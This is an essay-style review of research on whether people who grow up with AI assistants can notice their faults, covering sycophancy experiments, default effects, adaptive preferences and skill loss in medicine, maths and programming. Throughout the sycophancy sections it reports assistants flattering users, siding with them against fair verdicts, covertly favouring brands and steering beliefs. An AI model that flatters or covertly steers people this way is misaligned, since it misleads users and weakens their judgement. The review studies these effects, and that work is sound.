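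This looks like a shifted baseline in adults. They had learned that chatbots are friendly and agreeable, and judged the flattering reply against that standard. We can't tell from the interviews when they learned this, or whether they would have objected in 2022. The sample is also unusual for this purpose. Everyone was 18 to 29 and many were about 21, so they had gone through school without assistants but had used them for most of their adult lives.

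Experience with AI also helped people notice misbehaviour. One participant recognised invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match its claims. Another distrusted the product list because an assistant had once answered a request for advice with "random Amazon links". Both relied on memories of assistants misbehaving, which a teenager could have as easily as a 50-year-old. Participants' own ratings of how well they understood AI were not consistently related to how much they recognised.

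Shi and colleagues report an overall recognition rate of 83%, but also that people recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which is 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had defined the pattern for them.

Recognising manipulation didn't always put people off. Of the 25 people who saw that the flattering reply was manipulative, 8 still preferred it, compared with 1 of the 31 who recognised manipulation in the reply that favoured particular brands. One person described the flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". A company that counted complaints would hear much less about flattery than about adverts.

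### Flattery that people call objective

Advice about personal conflicts is harder to check, because there is often no correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

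In the team's main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Half used an assistant instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half used one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. People who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the responses 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again.

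When participants described the assistant in their own words, some called the agreeable version "objective" or "fair", or praised its "honest assessment". People who had talked to the agreeable version mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. Neither version was impartial, because the verdict of each was set before the conversation began. So people failed to notice a slant whether it was for or against them, although they liked the agreeable version much better.

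The participants' average age was about 36, so most had reached adulthood well before ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's age, personality, attitudes to AI and how much they used it. None of the traits they tested significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on how people rated the assistant, so there is no sign that some group of experienced adults saw through the flattery. The study could have missed a modest difference between groups, because detecting one takes a much larger sample than detecting the effect itself.

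The critical version makes it hard to say how much of the result came from flattery and how much from the absence of criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the versions differed enormously:

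| Version | Still correct after pressure | Respect, compared with the accurate version (5-point scale) | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns come from 200 people who each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version clearly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But they rated the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones about the same.

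These results don't show that people prefer false information. Participants never saw the test in which the versions gave up correct answers, and the policies they discussed had no correct answer. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its readiness to disagree, and people may have disliked only the tone.

People may have compared each version with the assistants they were used to. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, in tests where an impartial assistant would score about 50%. People who regard that as normal might not notice more agreement, but they would think an assistant that disagreed was rude. Another possible explanation is that people simply dislike being contradicted, as they did long before chatbots existed. Naveed and Fain would have needed a group with no experience of assistants to tell the two explanations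 apart.

Their second experiment is closer to the case of the schoolgirl and her homework. Another 198 people wrote two short emails, received feedback on their drafts from one of the four versions, and revised them. People with the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic version, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The experiment covered only one sitting, and most adults can do the task reasonably well without help. It wasn't designed to test the worry about the girl, which is that she will learn less over ten years.

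### How regular use changes the comparison

In all of these experiments, people used the assistant once or a few times. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some participants discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, while others had no assistant. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

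By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral one were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with others as before, so the change was in how they judged that time. They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

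People seem to have begun judging their friends partly by comparison with the assistant. This matters for premise 4, that no other way of noticing makes up for the missing comparison, because talking to a frank friend is one of the best ways to find out that an assistant flatters. If frankness starts to feel like a lack of understanding, people may value it less. The study doesn't show that they did, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured satisfaction and didn't ask whether participants still listened to their friends' criticism.

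The effect was also small, at 0.20 standard deviations. This means that about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They tested one other explanation, that the sycophantic assistant had turned people against those they were in conflict with. In a separate study of 1,099 people, they found no sign of this after a single conversation.

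These three weeks are hard to compare with the five years that people took to get used to unusual weather. The weather study measured how long an old standard took to disappear, while Ibrahim and colleagues detected only a slight movement in one. Their result is therefore weak evidence that people adjust according to the number of experiences they have, in this case only 12 conversations, rather than the time that passes. They also found that people's growing preference for the assistant's advice appeared early and then persisted, so there is little evidence yet of a standard that keeps moving from week to week.

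In a separate study, the team let 500 people try all three assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. Many people could evidently feel the difference between the assistants, and most of those who could preferred the flattering one. Letting people choose between honest and flattering assistants would therefore not be enough to protect them, even if they remember life before AI assistants.

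### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Experiments can't show how often harmful steering happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, with values that were not really their own, or acting in ways they would not endorse. The researchers call this disempowerment. They found severe potential for it in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though it was more common in those about relationships and lifestyle.

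Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below the usual rate when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's judgement in place of their own, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to approve. Regret can serve as late feedback, but not for people who still hold a false belief, because they haven't found out that something went wrong.

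These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and an AI system decided which conversations counted. The study also doesn't compare age groups. Still, it suggests that ordinary users sometimes approve of an assistant that is misleading them, as Cheng and colleagues saw in the laboratory.

### What a pre-AI past is worth

Remembering life before AI assistants seems to help people little in noticing when an assistant steers them within a single conversation. In the book experiment, the share of people who noticed bias was about 12 percentage points higher in the persuasive chat than in the neutral one. Even if adults raised with AI couldn't detect the persuasion at all, only about one person in eight or nine would miss persuasion that people notice now.

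Inaccurate medical advice is riskier, and people caught it much more often. But they probably rejected the bad answers because they knew something about heartburn and fever. People can learn that at any age, whether or not they remember life before ChatGPT.

The pre-AI cohort may once have had a larger advantage and lost it. Most of the book buyers used assistants several times a week, so they could have grown used to being steered since 2022. Comparing them with adults who never use assistants would help test this, but only 90 of the 2,012 participants were non-users. That is about 18 in each of the five groups, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Either way, the advantage isn't there now, and parents and teachers who rely on it to protect children from a persuasive assistant will probably be disappointed.

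None of these experiments tested gradual change between versions, where remembering an earlier assistant could still help. They also didn't include people raised with AI, who might do worse for other reasons, such as knowing less about the subject or having nobody to ask. Those problems are separate from having no memory of earlier assistants, and more schooling or a second opinion could help with them.

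## Defaults and the absence of alternatives

Most people don't choose their first AI assistant. It comes with a phone, a school account or an employer's software, with the settings already chosen. Anyone who notices a fault can usually change the settings or try a rival, but many don't. Most Claude Code users, for instance, kept the lower reasoning setting in the spring of 2026. People raised with AI might have even less reason to switch, because they may never have used anything better.

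### How a default becomes a reference point

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways a default can affect a choice. People may take the default as advice from whoever set it (endorsement). Keeping it is also easier than changing it. Finally, people may feel that they already own the default option (endowment), so they use it as a reference point and judge every alternative by what they would lose.

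All of this could apply to the girl whose assistant praises her homework. If her school supplied the assistant, she may assume her teachers approve of its comments. She would have to find the right menu to change its tone. An assistant that praised her less would feel like a loss, even if it gave better advice.

A small calculation shows how endowment works. Suppose the girl would gain 3 units of useful advice and lose 2 units of pleasantness by switching to a frank assistant. Someone who weighed gains and losses equally would switch. But people tend to give losses more weight, and if she counts them double, the switch is worth 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, so she stays. A classmate with the same tastes who started with the frank assistant would value the opposite switch at 2 − (2 × 3) = −4 and also stay. If people multiply losses by λ, both girls keep what they have unless one benefit is more than λ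 times the other.

The numbers are illustrative, and they apply only if the girl knows what frank advice is worth. If she has never had any, she may value it at 1 unit instead of 3, which would make switching look even worse to her.

### Pensions and organ donors

The best-known studies of defaults are about pensions and organ donation. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of those hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had had more time to sign up. The default also affected how much people saved and how they invested it. Many of the new employees kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, which few earlier employees had chosen.

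Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

National figures showed a larger gap. In European countries where people had to opt in, at most 28% were registered donors, while at least about 86% counted as donors where they had to opt out. But the second figure includes everyone who had never thought about it. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised actual donations by only about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many, including hospitals' capacity to carry out transplants. Similarly, if an AI company found that 95% of users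 kept the default tone, that figure would reveal little about what they wanted.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out rules, covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes/no choices. The results varied widely. Uptake rose significantly in 46 comparisons, did not change significantly in ten and fell significantly in two. Defaults had the largest effect on consumer choices, the category most like choosing an AI assistant.

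Two coders also rated how strongly each study relied on endorsement, ease and endowment. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment seemed strong, but ease made no measurable difference, perhaps because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

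The average could be too high if researchers tend to publish successes but not failures. This possibility caused a dispute in 2022 about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. A default is one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues had combined 447 results and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for unpublished failures and reported 0.04.

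Their results were less damaging for defaults. In the category that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. In their 2022 letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues also calculated averages near zero but named defaults as an exception, based on the work of Jachimowicz and colleagues. However, Johnson co-wrote that work and Goldstein co-wrote the letter, so the exception did not come from outsiders.

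Other critics disagreed about what the average means. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, pointed out that the published results stop abruptly around zero, as they would if unfavourable results went unpublished. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging such different studies, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation was an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the corrected averages are near zero partly because the models assume a symmetrical spread of effects, including many negative ones that nobody published. Those results may exist, but it is also possible that most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones. Under the same models, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44.

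Defaults are probably among the more reliable nudges, but the estimate of 0.68 may well be too high. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a separate estimate of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 results, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults had little or no advantage when people had longer to decide. A default could still have a lasting effect on someone who uses an assistant for ten years, because that person may never spend time deciding which assistant to use.

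### Paying people to try another search engine

Search engines provide the closest technological test. In the spring of 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited American computer users and tracked their search engine use for about two months. Of the 1,461 who stayed to the end, 96% had started with Google. They asked some of the Google users to choose a default search engine and paid others to use Bing.

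| What the researchers did | What Google users did next |
| --- | --- |
| Asked them to choose a default and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Paid them to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 33% of those who had switched kept Bing |
| Paid them to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | Those who accepted still used Bing for 46% of searches two months later |

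Asking people to choose made almost no difference, which means few people were using Google only because they hadn't got round to switching. Using Bing for two weeks had a large effect. In a survey at the end, 66% of those who had decided to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate the reasons for staying with a default. In simplified form, it is:

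share of people who leave the default = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − k)

φ is the share of people who never reconsider, Δ is how much better people believe the alternative is, and k is the cost of switching. S converts the result into the share of people whose own tastes favour the alternative. The researchers estimated that k was close to zero and φ was 34%. But Google users who had not tried Bing also underrated it, so Δ was too low. An active choice removes φ and k but leaves Δ unchanged.

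By contrast, 14% of Bing users moved to Google when the researchers asked them to choose a search engine. Paying other Bing users to try Google before choosing made no significant difference, presumably because they already knew what it was like. Only 65 Bing users took part, so this result is tentative.

Among people still using Bing two months after the two-day payment, 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% preferred Bing. Usage figures alone therefore can't show whether people keep a new default out of inattention or preference. Some of the Claude Code users who kept the lower setting may likewise have preferred its faster replies. Finding out would take a similar experiment with AI assistants, and nobody seems to have published one.

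The researchers also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some of the people they had paid to use it. These people rated Bing's links as less relevant and clicked the top one much less often. Yet Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although the true fall might be as large as 9 points. People evidently noticed that the results were worse, but most did not leave Bing because of it. One possible reason is that Google users had expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

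Offering AI-native people a menu of assistants would probably change little, then, while a few weeks with a different assistant might change more. In the search model, for example, showing people a choice of search engines when they install a browser would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Making them start with Bing and offering the choice later would cut Google's share by 15 points, without leaving users worse off on average.

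Experience does not guarantee a better choice, though. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had tried three assistants most often picked the sycophantic one. The search users were also adults who knew that rivals existed, and most had probably seen Bing before. Someone who has only had one kind of assistant may not know that other kinds exist.

### Students who grew up with a censored internet

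Chen and Yang (2019) studied people much closer to that position. *The Impact of Media Censorship* reports an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, most of whom had grown up with an internet on which the government blocked many foreign news sites. The researchers gave some of them free software to bypass the censorship and followed them for 18 months.

Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of these students never activated the software, and hardly any of the rest used it to read foreign news. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to visit uncensored news sites, using newsletters and quizzes that paid for correct answers. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about politically sensitive events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy.

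The students had not wanted uncensored news because they underestimated its value to them, much as Google users underestimated Bing. Growing up without uncensored news had lowered their demand for it, but not permanently. This is encouraging for people raised with AI, because it suggests that a fairly short period of experience with an alternative can partly make up for having grown up without one, though it also suggests that they won't seek out that experience themselves.

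Students passed some of what they learned to their roommates, but the effect was small. So a few teenagers who have used a frank assistant may not change their friends' standards much. The analogy has limits, because news from a blocked site contains facts that students could not have known otherwise, while a frank assistant mostly offers a different judgement of the same essay. Students also knew that censorship existed, whereas a user may not know that an assistant is holding back criticism.

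### Adaptive preferences

A person can also learn that something better exists and still not want it. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available. The political theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On Elster's account, the adjustment happens without the person realising it. It differs from deliberately giving up a desire and from changing one's mind after learning something.

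The economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea to criticise measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are. One of Sen's examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, generally a more deprived group. Sen argued that people who have little hope of improvement may learn to expect little and stop complaining.

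The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a case in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that is closer to a shifting baseline. Women in a dry region of southern India were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it, because they had never known anything else. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand clean water and electricity.

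The girl with the flattering assistant is more like these women than like the fox, who wanted the grapes before deciding they were sour, because she has never wanted frank criticism and then given it up. Nussbaum's example also suggests that information alone can sometimes change what people accept, although a lack of clean water causes suffering that unearned praise does not.

But her liking for praise may not be adaptive. Some people who have had both kinds of feedback prefer the gentler kind, and calling their preference adaptive would be a convenient way to ignore them. Elster's distinction between adaptation and learning suggests a test. Researchers could give her a frank assistant for a month and, if she came to prefer it, return her to the flattering one. A preference that followed whatever she was using would change back, while one based on learning should last. The search experiment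 could not separate the two, because many people who kept Bing said both that it was better than expected and that they had got used to it.

### People who condemned what they were born into

Some people born into slavery or rigid caste systems have opposed them, which would be hard to explain if people simply came to accept the conditions of their childhood. Frederick Douglass, born into slavery in Maryland around 1818, had no memory of freedom. In his 1845 autobiography, he recalled comparing himself with white boys his age in Baltimore, telling them that they would be free at twenty-one while he would be a slave for life. In an 1852 speech, he appealed instead to a principle, condemning slavery as a betrayal of the Declaration of Independence.

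Neither argument requires memory of a better past. This is a serious objection to premise 4, which assumes that people without such a memory have no adequate substitute for one. Sarah and James, the teenagers from Berry's essay, reasoned about AI in the same two ways.

Apparent acceptance can also be misleading. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that powerless people often criticise in private what they seem to accept in public, because open complaint is dangerous. Sen's widows may have known they were ill and seen no point in mentioning it. A pupil who never complains about the school's assistant may dislike it and assume that nobody would listen.

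Principled critics look more common in history than they were, because their books and speeches survive, while people who accepted their situation left fewer records of doing so. Many of the most effective critics also had help. Frederick Douglass, for example, learned to read and found arguments against slavery in a schoolbook of speeches. Slavery was also cruel, so he didn't need a theory to know that something was wrong.

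Comparison with other places doesn't always lead to criticism either. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not get a signal. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that those who could watch it were more satisfied with the East German regime. The paper suggests that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life in the East easier to bear. Like the students in Beijing, many viewers did not use their access to seek political information.

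### Which pattern to expect with AI

People raised with AI are most likely to criticise faults that hurt them or break a rule they already know. A child who has never known life without AI can still be annoyed when an assistant invents a source and the teacher takes marks off. Most children also learn early that it is wrong to hide being paid for a recommendation, so they should object to secret advertising once they discover it.

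Flattery is different because it is pleasant. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who recognised flattery as manipulation tolerated it far more often than people who recognised brand promotion. The norms about flattery are also less clear. People learn to be honest, but also kind and encouraging, and an overgenerous comment on an essay can pass for kindness. Subtle steering of opinions is a harder case because, although most people would object to it in principle, they have to notice it first.

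If only some assistants flattered, pupils who moved between them might notice. But every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic, so a pupil who showed her essay to five popular assistants would probably get praise from all of them and conclude that it was good. She is in a worse position than the students in Beijing, who could find uncensored news once someone gave them a reason to look. To check the praise, she may have to look beyond AI assistants, to a strict teacher, an exam result or a written standard for how assistants should behave.

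## The skills needed to check an assistant

A person can have high standards and still be unable to tell that an answer is wrong. Suppose a girl's AI assistant flatters her writing, and a strict teacher convinces her that every essay has faults. She now distrusts the praise, but if she never learned how an argument fits together, she won't know which paragraph is weak. In signal detection terms, the teacher has lowered her threshold for reporting a fault (c) without improving her ability to tell weak writing from strong (d′).

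Someone may lack a skill because they lost it when an assistant took over the work, or because they never acquired it. Losing a skill through disuse is mainly a risk for people who learned it before AI did the work for them, while never acquiring it is the problem specific to people raised with AI. A 50-year-old programmer who learns a new language with an assistant also risks not acquiring the skill, but only in that language, while a child runs this risk with almost everything school teaches. Someone who lost a skill may also regain it with some practice, whereas someone who never had it must start from the beginning.

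### Doctors who got used to help

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

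In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. These patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, since the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the whole sample. The largest falls were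 also at the two clinics that started with the highest detection rates, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the system couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the study's data don't show which.

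Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. They may instead have stopped searching carefully, which they could start doing again the next day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI's help become less motivated and focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using a polyp detector.

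A newer study supports this more hopeful reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
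| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76–1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, though the two teams counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be real but temporary.

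The Norwegian result is less reassuring about learners. The inexperienced doctors' increase in the table almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination, even though these doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the final phase. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The study therefore can't rule out that AI slowed their learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

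The evidence that AI makes experienced professionals lose skills is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two colleagues described that study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it.

### Learning mathematics with and without hints

Randomised experiments give better evidence about failure to acquire a skill. The largest one described here took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes into three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam without notes or computers.

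During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers also gave it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
| --- | --- | --- |
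| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The 17% is a relative figure. Students with only books averaged about 32 points out of 100 on the exam, and those with GPT Base averaged about 5 points less, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, considers two explanations. GPT Base may have taught students wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for one. But students did not do significantly worse on exam problems when GPT Base had made logical errors on the matching practice problems. The researchers think it more likely that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did too little of the work themselves.

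GPT Tutor prevented nearly all of the harm, so the harm seems to come from how an assistant helps rather than from using one at all. GPT Tutor had both the hints and the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also didn't improve exam results, even though students did far better during practice.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something for their work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, or even for the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

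According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging (finding out why code doesn't work), the skill people most need for checking an assistant's code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while the AI group ran into a median of one.

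More experienced programmers also learned less with AI, so having learned to program before AI assistants existed did not protect them when the material was new. How they used the assistant seemed to matter more:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
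| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. Those who asked the assistant to check their code learned the least, although they might seem the most careful. But these groups were tiny. People also chose their own way of working, so weaker programmers may simply have needed more help with errors. Participants received a flat fee and had no particular reason to remember Trio.

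### When AI helps people learn

At least one careful experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test they took without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

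The tasks may explain much of the difference from the Turkish result. The American test had five multiple-choice questions about facts and concepts, and a chatbot is good at explaining those. The Turkish exam required students to solve problems, which they could learn only by solving some. The American students also used AI more often for explanations than for writing. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write without it.

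*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes more results that fit this pattern. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's work, but they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse once it was taken away. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In an experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

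None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether people raised with AI will lack the skills to check it. The Turkish students used a chatbot in four lessons, and the programmers used one for about half an hour. If a child learned a little less in every lesson for ten years, the loss could be large, because later subjects build on earlier ones. It could also stay small if teachers could tell from exams without AI which students had fallen behind. No study has followed children long enough to find out.

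### Do people know what they can't do?

Overconfidence makes a missing skill more dangerous, because people who don't realize they can't judge an answer are less likely to ask for help. According to *Cognitive Debt*, a review of research on how AI affects thinking, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that people using AI overestimated how well they had done, whatever their level of skill. Usually the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. People who knew more about AI were even more overconfident, which suggests that general lessons on how AI works may not solve the problem.

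The most widely quoted example comes from METR's 2025 study of 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The finding of a slowdown is itself now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 programmers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for those who had been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part.

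Those refusals also show how quickly people can lose their baseline for work done without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them unaided. One compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Similarly, in an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If nobody is willing to work without an assistant, researchers and users cannot measure what it contributes.

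It is unknown whether people still misjudge their speed with AI as badly as they did in 2025. In a survey of 349 technical workers early this year, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The only study METR knows of that has measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people is its own from 2025. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that study.

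Misjudging how fast one works with AI is also different from failing to notice that one has learned less, and the results on learning conflict. The Turkish students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. But Shen and Tamkin's AI group reported learning less than the others, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it expected too large an effect. So people can sometimes tell how AI has affected their learning, at least when they have just taken a test.

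### Checking without being able to do the task

People often check work they couldn't do themselves. Few people could find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A user can check a quotation against the original book or run a program to see whether it works. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, everyone with AI completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Many of the AI users understood little of their code, but they could see that it ran.

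A program that runs can still contain faults, and someone has to decide what to test. A person who has never heard of leap years won't check whether a calendar program handles 29 February. The assistant can write the tests too, but it may leave out the same cases it overlooked in the program.

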